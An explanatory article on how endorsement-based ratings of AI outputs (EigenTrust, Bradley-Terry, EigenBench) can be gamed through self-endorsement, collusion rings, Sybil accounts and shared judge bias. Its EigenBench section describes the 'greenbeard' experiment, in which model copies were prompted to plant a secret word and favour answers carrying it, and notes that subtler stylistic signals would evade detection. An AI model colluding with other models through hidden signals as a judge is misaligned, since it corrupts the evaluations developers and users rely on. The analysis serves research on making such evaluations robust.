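# Collusion and manipulation in endorsement-based rating of AI outputs

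## How ratings by endorsement work and how they can be gamed

Endorsement-based rating scores the outputs of AI systems by the support they attract, without comparing them to a correct answer. Raters may be people or models, and a language model that acts as a rater is called a judge model. A rater endorses an output by voting for it, giving it a positive rating or preferring it to another output. A scoring rule then turns the endorsements into a number or a rank. In many systems the raters also rate each other, and a rater's standing determines how much its next endorsement counts. Anyone who gains from a high score has a reason to arrange endorsements. Scores can also rise without any arrangement when raters happen to share a taste or make the same mistake.

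Much of what developers want to measure has no agreed correct answer. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of kindness, since behaviour that one person finds kind may strike another as fawning. For other outputs, such as a legal summary or a long piece of code, an expert could tell better versions from worse ones, but models produce them far faster than experts can read them. Judge models came into use partly for this reason. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes them as a scalable approximation of human preferences, which are very costly to collect.

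On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and ranks them on a leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the platform, announced the release of 100,000 of these votes for research. Other systems attach money to endorsements. Steemit, a social media platform built on a blockchain, pays both authors and voters in cryptocurrency. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that votes there count for more when the voter has a larger financial stake, so users can buy influence.

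Developers also use endorsements to train language models. A preference label records that a rater preferred one output to another. Developers fit a reward model to many such labels, then use its predictions of raters' preferences to guide the language model's training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that models on a leaderboard are compared many times, while a given pair of responses in training data is compared only once. If the label for that pair is false, there is no second vote on the pair to outweigh it.

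### From endorsements to scores

An endorsement matrix is a table with a row for each rater and a column for each party that can receive support. The entry in row i, column j is the share of rater i's support that goes to party j, so every row adds up to 1. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) uses such a table for file-sharing networks. Each user scores every other user by subtracting unsatisfactory downloads from satisfactory ones and replacing negative results with zero, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores they gave. The division stops raters from gaining influence by giving enormous scores, but the resulting shares lose information. A zero can mean a bad experience or no experience, and two parties with equal shares may both be excellent or both mediocre.

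Suppose A, B, C and D rate one another's AI-written answers. A has endorsed B three times and C once. B has endorsed A and C twice each, and C has endorsed A and B twice each. D has endorsed only C, forty times.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's support | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shares of B's support | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shares of C's support | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares of D's support | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
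| Score by counting | 4 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| Score by averaging | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Score by weighting | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0 |

Counting adds up the raw endorsements. The auction site eBay did this with the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other over six months. In the example, D's many endorsements of C are enough to put C far ahead.

Averaging takes the mean of each column of the matrix, so D's forty endorsements together count as much as one rater's. C still leads because D gives its whole row to C, while the other raters split theirs.

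Weighting multiplies each row by the rater's own score before adding. The scores and weights depend on each other, but one can start with equal weights and repeat the calculation until the scores settle. The resulting scores form an eigenvector. Nobody endorses D, so D ends up with no weight and C falls to third place. The rule relies on the assumption that those who perform well also rate well. Kamvar and colleagues assumed that users who are honest about the files they supply are likely to be honest in their reports too. Weighting also adds a motive for cheating, since a higher score gives a rater more influence over everybody else's score.

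### Pairwise votes, Bradley-Terry and Elo

Visitors to Chatbot Arena have no scores of their own, and each vote compares only two models. The site could simply average every model's win rate, but a model that had met strong opponents would then look worse than it is. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, the site began with Elo ratings and then moved to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor j has a positive strength s_j, and

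P(j beats k) = s_j / (s_j + s_k).

The fitting procedure picks the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Only ratios matter, so doubling every strength changes no prediction.

The World Chess Federation uses the Elo scale, on which a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a competitor's strength, plus a constant. A lead of 100 points therefore means a strength ratio of 10 to the power of 1/4, or about 1.78. Since 1.78 / (1.78 + 1) is 0.64, the stronger competitor should win 64% of the time. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 91%.

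Bradley-Terry assumes an unbiased sample of comparisons and has no way to distinguish forged votes from honest ones. Suppose two equally good models have met 100 times and won 50 each. Adding 39 false votes for one of them changes the record from 50–50 to 89–50 and gives that model a fitted lead of 100 points. The error can also spread to models outside the rigged match, because Bradley-Terry chains comparisons together. If j leads k by 100 points and k leads l by 100, the formula predicts that j beats l 76% of the time, whether or not the two have ever met.

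### Forms of manipulation

Self-endorsement is the simplest attack. A model that ranks ten answers, one of them its own, puts its own first. Self-endorsements appear on the diagonal of the endorsement matrix, which an operator can set to zero. *A Trust and Reputation System for IoT Exploiting Distributed Ledger Technology* (2021) treats self-endorsement as easy to prevent when identities are fixed, and collusion and fake identities as harder to prevent.

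In reciprocal endorsement, two developers whose models rate each other each instruct their own model to give the other's answers full marks, whatever their quality. Mutual praise alone does not prove such a deal, though. Prost cites an analysis of eBay that found its feedback overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, and fear of retaliation is one reason people hold back criticism in public.

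Members of a collusion ring can avoid trading endorsements directly. If X endorses Y, Y endorses Z and Z endorses X, a search for reciprocal pairs finds nothing. Even the simpler case, in which every member endorses every other, is hard to detect in a large network. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru note that finding such a clique is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every instance quickly. They also describe looser groups whose members never interact and only give bad ratings to each other's critics.

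One party can use Sybil identities to manipulate ratings without partners, for example by opening fifty accounts and having forty-nine of them vote for the fiftieth. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) describes this as adding rows and columns to the matrix. Averaging offers no protection, since each new row counts as a full rater. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) observes that it matters a great deal how hard it is to get an identity. When identities are easy to get, a rater with a bad record can also drop the old account and start afresh. *Fortytwo* (2025), a design for a network of AI nodes that rank each other's answers, considers attacks in which Sybil nodes push the attacker's answers to the top and build up false reputations while suppressing honest nodes.

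Prost reports a mathematical result by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric scoring rule is immune to Sybil identities. A symmetric rule depends only on the pattern of endorsements, not on who gives or receives them. An attacker could in principle build a fake copy of the whole network and take the top position in it, and a symmetric rule would have to give that position the same score as the real one. The result does not apply to some rules that start from a trusted seed, which is a set of raters chosen in advance as reliable.

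A supporter of one model can also vote against its rivals by waiting for its closest competitor to appear and voting for whichever model is facing it. In the experiments in *Flow-based reputation*, slandering a target had roughly ten times the effect of self-promotion, because attackers could directly change their own rating of the target but had no rating of themselves to change. A system that accepts only positive ratings prevents this attack, but as Hoffman and colleagues point out, honest participants then cannot report someone who is promoting himself.

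Most of these schemes need raters to know whose output they are rating, so hiding names is a natural defence. A developer can get around this by training its models to include an unusual word in their answers as a secret signal, and to prefer any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues tested a version of this, calling it the "greenbeard effect", a term from evolutionary biology for organisms that carry a visible mark and favour others with the same mark.

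### Agreed collusion and shared bias

Collusion requires coordination, either through an agreement or because one party controls several accounts. Judges that share a bias can favour the same model without colluding. For example, if three judge models all prefer long answers, a long-winded model gains from all three. A judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs (self-preference) or those of related models (family preference) also counts as bias when there is no agreement.

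Coordinated raters support particular parties, so their coordination shows up in who endorses whom. *Fortytwo* compares the mutual support between two nodes with the expected level. Above a threshold, typically 1.2 times that level, its formula cuts the weight of the suspected node's ratings exponentially. The penalty coefficient is typically 10 to 20; at 10, an excess of 0.2 over the threshold leaves about 14% of the original weight. Under any test of this kind, two excellent nodes that rightly rank each other highly will appear to be colluding unless the expected level already allows for their quality.

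Raters that share a bias tend to be wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine judge models with known labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper estimates that the nine judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a set of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family, prompt style, nor training seed simply explained the shared errors. Both calculations need correct labels, and a shortage of such labels is a main reason for using endorsements.

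Collusion and shared bias need different remedies. Making accounts expensive or expelling suspicious ones does nothing about a shared bias, because every rater is genuine and follows the rules. It helps instead to recruit raters with different weaknesses, check samples against human judgment or known answers, and put less confidence in unanimous verdicts. But a varied panel gives little protection if one person controls half of its members. Family preference, in which related judges favour one another, is hard to distinguish from collusion using the matrix alone, because it produces the same block of high entries as a ring would.

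### Grades of evidence

An attack counts as observed in use if researchers found it in a running system with real participants. *The challenge of decentralized marketplaces* (2017) describes such a case in Maze, a file-sharing network whose operators looked for collusion among their users. They searched for users who repeatedly uploaded the same content to earn points, groups that exchanged files mainly with each other, and spam accounts that fed points to a main account. Different detectors sometimes flagged the same users, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Such evidence shows that people had the motive and the means to carry out the attack. It probably understates the problem, since it leaves out colluders who escaped the detectors.

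An attack counts as shown in an experiment if researchers carried it out themselves on real raters or a real platform. The secret-word test belongs in this grade because the judges were actual language models, although the researchers had told them to cheat. Such a test can show that an attack works under the chosen conditions, but not whether anyone has tried it for gain.

In a simulated attack, invented participants follow rules that the researchers wrote. Kamvar and colleagues tested their file-sharing scheme this way. Prost also ran a proposed combination of reputation signals on synthetic data, and says that its effectiveness in practice is not yet established. A simulated attacker uses only the strategies its programmer thought of, so a defence that works in simulation may still fail against a real attacker who tries something else.

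## EigenTrust: weighting each rater by its own reputation

In the early 2000s, users of file-sharing networks such as Gnutella downloaded files directly from each other's computers, known as peers, and nobody checked what peers offered. Malicious peers answered almost any search with a decoy that did not work. Blacklisting decoys would have achieved little because a peer can produce unlimited new ones, so Kamvar and colleagues scored the peers instead. Their algorithm, EigenTrust, is the best-known form of weighting. Chang and colleagues later applied the same calculation to language models that judge one another.

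### The calculation

Suppose peer i has never dealt with peer k. It can ask the peers it has downloaded from how much they trust k, and weight each answer by how much it trusts the peer that gave it. If T is the endorsement matrix, the result is the sum over all j of T_ij × T_jk. Repeating the step brings in the opinions of the peers those peers trust, and so on. If the network is well enough connected, every peer ends up with the same list of scores. That list is the eigenvector from the previous section, the row vector t that satisfies t = tT.

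The same scores describe a random walk in which a walker at peer i moves next to peer j with probability T_ij. Over a long walk, the share of time the walker spends at j is j's score. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses the same idea with links in place of endorsements. Its walker is an imaginary surfer who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web.

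The walk also shows what a collusion ring can do. If the members of a group endorse only each other, a walker who enters the group never leaves, and the group eventually collects all the trust. EigenTrust prevents this with restarts. At every step there is a probability a that the walker drops the trail and jumps to a member of the trusted seed, whose members Kamvar and colleagues call pre-trusted peers. The full rule is

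t = (1 − a)tT + ap.

Here p is the probability that a restart lands on each peer. With three seed peers, p is 1/3 for each of them and 0 for everybody else. The algorithm finds t as before, by repeating the calculation until the scores settle, but it starts from t = p instead of equal weights. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. A peer that has endorsed nobody has an empty row in the matrix. The algorithm fills that row with p, as if the peer had endorsed the seed peers.

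File-sharing networks had no central server to do this arithmetic, and a peer that calculated its own score could lie about it. Kamvar and colleagues had several other peers, called score managers, calculate each peer's score instead. A hash function turns the peer's address into an unpredictable number that determines its managers, so attackers cannot arrange to manage their own scores. If the managers report different results, the majority decides.

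### A five-party example

Suppose A and B each give half of their support to the other and half to C. C gives 45% of its support to A, 45% to B and 10% to D. D and E endorse only each other. The table shows each party's final share of all trust, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Restart rule | A | B | C | D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Restarts to all five equally, a = 0.15 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 50 |
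| Restarts to A and B only, a = 0.05 | 21 | 21 | 20 | 38 |
| Restarts to A and B only, a = 0.15 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 14 |
| Restarts to A and B only, a = 0.5 | 39 | 39 | 20 | 2 |

Without restarts, D and E end up with all the trust, although their only outside support is the tenth of C's trust that passes to D at each step. None of that trust comes back, so the other three raters' trust eventually falls to zero.

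Restarts let trust out of the pair slowly. With a = 0.15, trust that enters the pair stays for an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7 steps. When restarts go only to A and B, C holds 25.5% of the trust and passes 0.85 × 0.1 of that to D at each step, which is about 2.2% of the total. Multiplying 2.2% by 6.7 gives the 14% in the table. The pair therefore holds more than half as much trust as C, although C gave D only a tenth of its support.

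With uniform restarts, two out of every five jumps land on D or E, so the pair would hold 40% even if C withdrew its endorsement. If D and E brought in five more accounts that endorsed only members of the ring, the ring's share would rise from 50% to 75%. When restarts go only to A and B, the ring's share stays at 14% even with the five extra accounts, because C's endorsement is still the only one that comes from outside the ring.

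Raising a shrinks the ring's share further, but it also makes the ratings matter less. At a = 0.5, A and B together hold 78% of all trust, largely because someone chose them for the seed. Lapinskas, Levi and colleagues (2018) treat web ranking as a game between rankers and spammers, who alter links to promote their own pages. They assess ranking rules on spam resistance and distortion, and choosing a is a small instance of the problem of weighing the two.

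### The simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network with 63 honest peers, three of them in the seed, and varied the share of malicious peers from 0% to 70% of the total. The malicious peers linked themselves to the ten best-connected peers to see as many searches as possible. Honest peers passed on a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. A peer looking for a file chose among those offering it with probability proportional to their scores, except that 10% of the time it picked one with a score of zero. For comparison, they ran the same network with downloaders choosing at random.

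In the test of collusion, the malicious peers formed a ring in which each served only bad files and gave all its support to the next. When 40% of peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were bad if sources were chosen at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. The ring did no better than malicious peers acting separately. Kamvar and colleagues credit the seed for this and report that the ring's scores rose sharply without it. Much of the remaining 10% came from honest mistakes.

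This test was easy in one respect, because peers that serve only decoys never earn an endorsement from an honest peer. The simulated ring therefore had no equivalent of C's support for D, and restarts were bound to defeat it. The paper also assumes that the scores are calculated correctly. It concedes that a group with more than 40% of the network could outvote the honest score managers, which weakens its claim to work with up to 70% malicious peers.

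In another experiment, the attackers served some genuine files to earn endorsements. The network had 53 honest peers, again including a seed of three, and 20 malicious ones. The attackers did most damage when half of their files were genuine, which made 28% of all downloads bad. Kamvar and colleagues argue that this strategy serves the attackers poorly, because once more than a fifth of their files were genuine, each further increase added more good files to the network than bad ones. Attackers who serve more bad files than good ones also lose their endorsements in the long run, since EigenTrust subtracts the bad from the good.

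The most efficient attack split the malicious peers into two groups. The "spies" served only genuine files and built up good scores, then endorsed only the second group, which served nothing but decoys. With 500 genuine uploads, the attackers got about 5,000 decoys downloaded, roughly twice what camouflage achieved for the same effort. EigenTrust still let through fewer decoys than random choice did, but it could not catch the spies because it scores peers by the files they supply, and the spies' files were genuine.

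The spies break the assumption behind weighting, that those who perform well also rate well. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, a survey of trust systems, treat such spies as a general type of attacker, who provides good service to collect honest praise, then rates others dishonestly regardless of their service. Some researchers conclude that a good provider cannot be presumed to be a good rater. Awasthi and Singh (2016), in *Absolute Trust*, defend the presumption, but only when peers are not competing. That may hold for people who swap music, but it is much less plausible for companies whose models rate each other's answers.

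An attacker can also behave well until it is trusted and then start misbehaving. EigenTrust subtracts bad files from good ones, so a peer that has sent a user 100 good files can send the same user 99 bad ones before its balance reaches zero. A peer that sends one virus in every hundred files keeps an almost perfect record. Kamvar and colleagues admit that EigenTrust does not deal with this last case, and recommend it for networks where people do not share executable programs.

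### No symmetric rule is Sybil-proof

The 2003 paper discusses Sybil identities but reports no simulation of them. Because 10% of downloads are reserved for peers with a score of zero, an attacker can create thousands of new peers, let each one serve a single decoy, and then replace it with another. Honest newcomers depend on the same 10%, and downloaders would rarely pick them among so many fakes. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making identities harder to create, for instance by asking whoever opens an account to read distorted text from an image.

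Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, ask whether a scoring rule can withstand fake identities by itself. They treat the ratings as a fixed graph, with participants as points and endorsements as arrows. In this kind of model, according to Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016), an attacker can split into several accounts and divide its existing endorsements among them, but it cannot create new ones from outsiders. A rule is rank-Sybil-proof if nobody can overtake or draw level with a better-placed participant in this way, and value-Sybil-proof if nobody can raise their own score in this way.

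Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, except the useless one that gives everybody the same score. Symmetric rules look only at the pattern of endorsements. Counting, averaging and PageRank with uniform restarts are all symmetric.

The proof works by duplicating the network. In any network where w ranks above v, v can open one new account for every participant and have the new accounts endorse each other exactly as the originals do. This creates two identical networks with no endorsements between them. Swapping every participant with its double leaves the pattern of endorsements unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give w and w's double the same score. Since v controls w's double, v now has an account that ranks level with w, without any new endorsements from outside.

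D in the previous section's four-party example could do this. Nobody endorsed D, so weighting gave it a score of zero. Suppose D opens four accounts that copy A, B, C and D, including the forty endorsements of C. If the calculation starts with equal weights for all eight accounts, D's copy of B ties with B for first place.

Limiting how many accounts anyone can open makes it harder to copy a whole network, but it is not a general solution. Loiseau cites a stronger version of the theorem, which shows that every non-trivial symmetric rule fails on some network even if attackers can add only one extra account.

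### Asymmetric rules that escape

A rule that starts from a chosen source is not symmetric, so the copying trick fails against it. The attacker can copy the source, but the calculation does not start from the copy. This alone does not make a rule Sybil-proof, as EigenTrust shows. In the five-party example with restarts to A and B and a = 0.15, if E does not exist and D splits its support equally between A and B, D's score is 2.5%. If D then creates E as a fake account and the two endorse only each other, D's own score roughly triples to 7.8%, although the seed still limits the total that the ring can collect.

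Maximum flow does prevent this. It treats each endorsement as a pipe whose capacity is the endorsement's strength, and a participant's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the source. All flow to v's accounts must enter through endorsements from outsiders. Since v cannot increase the capacity of those endorsements, none of its accounts can score more than v did before, which makes maximum flow value-Sybil-proof.

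Scoring accounts by the maximum flow of endorsement from the source is not rank-Sybil-proof, because an account v can still raise its rank by lowering the scores of others. Suppose the source endorses v with strength 2 and w with strength 1, and v endorses w with strength 2. The flow to w is 3, one unit directly and two through v, so w ranks above v, which has 2. Now v splits into two unconnected accounts, one that receives the source's endorsement and one that endorses w. No flow can reach w through v any more, so w falls to 1, while v's first account keeps its 2 and ranks above w.

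According to Loiseau, a rule called PathRank is safe in both respects. It ranks participants by their shortest chain of endorsements from the source, with a strong endorsement counting as a short link. If w is closer to the source than v, the shortest chain to w cannot pass through v, so v cannot cut it. v's fake accounts also cannot be closer to the source than v was. PathRank also keeps participants from improving their rank by rating others dishonestly. No symmetric rule does this if an extra endorsement never hurts the participant who receives it.

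Cheng and Friedman describe a wider family of rules that score participants by the paths or flows leading to them from a source, and give conditions under which these rules are Sybil-proof. For scores to be Sybil-proof, adding accounts to a path must not increase its value, and neither must splitting it into parallel paths. Ranks are Sybil-proof as well if only the best path counts, as in PathRank.

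This protection requires discarding information. PathRank uses only one chain of endorsements, so a participant with a single strong endorsement from the source outranks one endorsed by a hundred people slightly further away. Maximum flow uses more of the endorsements but takes a separate calculation for each participant. The guarantees also cover only one party with many accounts, not collusion among several real participants, and they assume a fixed graph, whereas real networks keep changing. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements for resisting Sybil attacks in networks whose members do work for each other.

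### The price of a trusted seed

Somebody has to choose the seed, and Kamvar and colleagues suggest using the network's designers and first users, who have little reason to damage what they built. They leave other ways of choosing to future research. Relying on a chosen seed brings back some of the central authority that file-sharing networks were meant to avoid. Using early users also assumes that they remain honest and that their judgment still suits the network after it has grown.

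The seed helps an attacker who captures part of it. If D replaced B in the seed of the five-party example, D and E would hold 57% of the trust at a = 0.15, compared with 50% under uniform restarts with no seed. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no seed peer should belong to a malicious group, and suggest keeping the seed very small. A small seed is easier to vet, but each member is more valuable to an attacker. The seed can also be kept secret to protect it. In the simulations, its members had above-average scores but rarely the highest ones, so an outsider could not identify them from the top of the ranking.

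Newcomers pose another difficulty because they start with a score of zero. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest peers in which every downloader chose the highest-scoring peer on offer. One peer pulled ahead and was on course to handle almost every request it could answer, and which peer did so varied between runs. Choosing in proportion to scores spread the work much better, and the peer that had pulled ahead then supplied 8% of downloads. But a peer with a score of zero would still never be chosen without the 10% chance reserved for such peers, and Sybil identities can flood the pool of peers eligible for it.

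Starting newcomers at zero discourages whitewashing, where someone with a bad record returns under a new name. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) lists whitewashing as one of three main threats to reputation systems, along with dishonest feedback and Sybil attacks. An entry fee also deters whitewashing, as Loiseau notes, though honest newcomers have to pay it too. Bittensor, a network that pays for AI outputs, weights raters by the money they have staked, so opening more accounts does not by itself bring more influence.

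Awasthi and Singh try to do without a seed. They also object that turning ratings into shares loses information. In their example of five peers, one has received two ratings of 0.6 and another has received four ratings between 0.3 and 0.4. A calculation like EigenTrust's ranks the peer with the four lower ratings first and the peer with the two 0.6 ratings last. One reason is that a rater who had dealt with only two peers gave the top-ranked peer 0.4 and the other 0.2. When these ratings are turned into shares, the lukewarm 0.4 becomes two thirds of that rater's support.

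Their alternative averages the ratings a peer has received, giving more weight to raters with higher scores, and then adjusts the result for the standing of those raters as a group. It doesn't convert ratings into shares, so the two ratings of 0.6 keep their value, and nobody has to choose a seed. But the formula treats all peers alike, so it is symmetric, and Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to it.

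## EigenBench: language models that judge one another

EigenBench applies EigenTrust's calculation to language models, without a trusted seed. Chang and colleagues, at Cornell University, designed it to measure how closely a model's behaviour follows a chosen set of values. They argue that human evaluation does not scale and that a single judge model is too limited, so every model in the group both answers questions and judges answers. The results are quite different from those obtained by asking models to describe their own values. When eight models rated their own kindness, Grok 4 gave itself full marks but came sixth on EigenBench, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks and came third.

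### From answers to scores

An EigenBench run needs a group of models, a set of scenarios and a constitution, which is a written list of criteria. The constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, one of which is that the judge should prefer an answer that shows real care over one that only appears caring. Many of the scenarios are questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as how humans will become extinct.

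For each comparison, two models answer the same scenario. A judge model reads each answer separately and writes a reflection on how well it fits the constitution. It then sees both answers and its reflections, and picks one answer or declares a tie. In one example from Chang and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 joked that people would trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse, and Grok 4 gave a more earnest reply. The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, found Grok's answer more compassionate. The procedure draws judges at random from the whole group, so a model sometimes judges its own answer.

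EigenBench then fits a Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends Bradley-Terry to allow for ties. Each judge has its own view of each competitor. If s_ij is the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i, the judge prefers j to k with probability

s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik + λ_i √(s_ij s_ik)).

λ_i measures how readily judge i declares a tie. The probability of a tie is the last term in the denominator divided by the whole denominator. If the two strengths are 4 and 1 and λ_i is 1, the judge prefers the stronger model with probability 4/7, prefers the weaker one with probability 1/7, and declares a tie with probability 2/7.

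EigenBench calculates the N² strengths for a group of N models from two short lists of numbers per model. A model's disposition, v_j, describes its answers, and its lens, u_i, describes what it pays attention to as a judge. To get s_ij, EigenBench multiplies the matching entries of u_i and v_j, adds the products and takes the exponential of the sum. This approach is called low-rank because a few underlying dimensions account for the whole table of strengths. In a test with 25 combinations of model and persona, a single dimension captured most of the signal. This suggests that the judges mostly ranked the answers in the same order and differed in how strongly they preferred one to another. Such agreement makes the scores stable, but a shared bias would also produce it.

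Each judge's strengths become one row of an endorsement matrix, which Chang and colleagues call the trust matrix. A tie counts half for each side, so in the example above the stronger model gets 5/7 of the judge's support and the weaker one 2/7. The scores are the eigenvector of this matrix, found as in EigenTrust but without restarts. Since an exponential is never zero, every judge gives some support to every model, so trust can always flow out of a collusion ring, though it may do so very slowly.

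The last step converts model j's share of all trust, t_j, to an Elo-like scale:

score_j = 1500 + 400 log10(N t_j).

A model with an average share of the trust scores 1500. With eight models, the average is 12.5%, so a model with 25% of the trust scores about 1620 and one with 6.25% scores about 1380. A model that held all the trust would score 1861. In a run with five models on universal kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1567 and DeepSeek v3 last with 1419. These scores correspond to 29% and 13% of the trust, so the most trusted judge counted only 2.3 times as much as the least trusted one.

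The choice of scenarios can matter more than these weights. When the same five models answered questions from the Open Assistant dataset instead, Grok 4 rose from fourth place to second and GPT 4.1 fell from third to last. Chang and colleagues describe the scores as relatively consistent across datasets, which is accurate for Gemini 2.5 Pro but overstates the consistency of the other four.

### Blinding and order-swapping

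EigenBench withholds the constitution from the models that answer a scenario, so they cannot tailor their answers to its criteria. Judges are not given the names of the models they compare. The instructions also forbid models to mention being an AI, which rules out the simplest way for a model to identify itself. But a developer who knows the constitution can still train a model on it beforehand, and anything in the text of an answer can still serve as a signature that identifies the model to a judge.

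Judge models often favour whichever answer they read first or last. To correct for this, EigenBench has the judge compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks the same position both times, EigenBench replaces both verdicts with ties. It keeps both verdicts if the judge prefers the same answer each time, or if one verdict is a tie and the other a preference.

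Writing reflections beforehand also reduced the bias, though not for every judge. In a test of five small models, GPT 4.1 Nano's bias towards the first answer fell from 0.42 to 0.24 with reflections. GPT 4o Mini's bias towards the second answer fell from 0.18 to 0.02, but its bias towards the first rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

None of this hinders a judge that rewards a secret word. The word stays in the answer when the order changes, so the judge picks the same answer both times and its verdicts stand. But the check turns many verdicts from an honest judge with a strong order bias into ties, so it can leave dishonest judges with more untied verdicts than honest ones.

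### The secret-word experiment

Chang and colleagues tested a ring of this kind in their "greenbeard" experiment. All participants ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and differed only in their prompts. Three had ordinary personas. The researchers added zero to five more copies of the model, prompted to include the word "plebeian" in every answer and, as judges, to prefer any answer that contained it. If both answers contained the word, or neither did, these copies had to judge by the constitution.

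The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew. Chang and colleagues report that the three ordinary personas were "relatively unaffected", but their plot cannot show that these personas kept their share of the trust. Before converting trust to scores, they rescaled the three personas' shares to add up to 1. If each persona started with a third of the trust and fell to 5% after five copies joined, rescaling would turn each 5% back into a third. The plot would then show all three at 1500 both before and after, even though the copies held 85% of the trust. Five honest newcomers would also have taken trust from the three personas, but would hold only about 63% of the total if all eight participants were equally good.

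The flat lines do show that the gaps among the three ordinary personas barely changed. Rescaling is a sensible way to study such gaps, and Chang and colleagues used it for this when they added two honest models to a group of four. None of the original four moved by more than 23 points. In the secret-word experiment, though, the prompt helped to keep the gaps stable, because it told the copies to judge honestly when neither answer contained the word. A ring that also voted against its closest rival would have changed the gaps.

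The copies often disobeyed their instructions, so the result is hard to generalise. Chang and colleagues add that compliant copies would probably dominate once they were in the majority. The weighting arithmetic suggests that even a minority could dominate. The table shows the copies' combined share of all trust, in percent, assuming that the three ordinary judges like all answers equally, no judge declares ties, and each copy prefers an answer with the secret word to one without it at a fixed rate.

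| Copies added to three ordinary models | Prefer the word 50% of the time | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 33 | 50 | 89 |
| Two | 40 | 55 | 74 | 96 |
| Five | 63 | 79 | 91 | 99 |

A single copy that prefers the word "plebeian" 90% of the time rates its own answers at a strength of 9 and those of the three others at 1 each, so it gives itself 9/12, or 75%, of its support. Each ordinary judge gives it 25%. Its share of trust, x, therefore satisfies x = 0.75x + 0.25(1 − x), so x = 0.5. Simple averaging would have given it 37.5%. Weighting raises this to 50% because a higher score makes the copy's vote for itself count for more. Real copies might do somewhat worse than the table suggests, since honest judges of kindness may dislike an answer with "plebeian" dropped into it.

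Models differ widely in how much a prompt changes their verdicts. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, gave judges personas such as "strict" and "lenient" and measured their accuracy on benchmarks. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points across the personas. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, when limited to very short verdicts, dropped from about 87% with no persona to 77% with the lenient one. These personas changed a judge's general attitude and did not name a feature to reward, so the results are little help in predicting how GPT 4.1 Mini should behave. But they suggest that a ring's success depends on which model its owner uses. A developer could also train the preference into a model's weights instead of prompting for it, which the experiment did not test.

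"Plebeian" is also an easy signal to catch, because a rare word would stand out if an operator searched for words that predict one judge's verdicts but not the others'. A signal spread over many small choices, such as punctuation and sentence length, would be much harder to find. Judges may even recognise and favour their own style without being told to.

### Do better-behaved models judge better?

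EigenBench gives high-scoring models more weight as judges, on the assumption that "kinder models are also better judges of kindness", which Chang and colleagues call the method's key insight. EigenTrust makes a similar assumption about file-sharers, that those who provide honest files also rate others honestly.

*Notes on EigenBench*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, broadly accepts the assumption but gives some cases in which it could fail. An excessively compliant model might overstate how compliant other models are, because it tends to give whatever rating it thinks the user wants. A sophisticated, normally compliant model could recognise excessive compliance without difficulty. A well-meaning but unsophisticated model might also misjudge answers from much more capable ones. The post describes the first case as pure speculation, but all of them depend on the difference between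 having a trait and being able to recognise it.

The problem is clearer when the trait is undesirable. If a constitution described dishonesty, EigenBench would give the most weight to the judges whose answers were most dishonest. Someone who wanted to know which models lie would be unlikely to choose those judges.

Another difficulty is that a model's kindness can change with its prompt. Chang and colleagues gave each of five models five different personas, including an empathetic one and a corporate one, and used each persona both for answering and for judging. The persona explained 79% of the variation in trust scores and the model explained 21%. They take the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, which seems right. But the split also means that whoever writes the prompt has more control over a participant's score, and so over its weight as a judge,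 than whoever picks the model.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the method could recover a known ranking by running it on GPQA, a set of 448 very hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and then judged each other's choices without an answer key. If two models had chosen the same option, the comparison counted as a tie. The resulting ranking disagreed with the models' order on a public GPQA leaderboard in 12 of the 105 pairs, a Kendall tau of about 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A random ranking would come this close about once in 200,000 tries.

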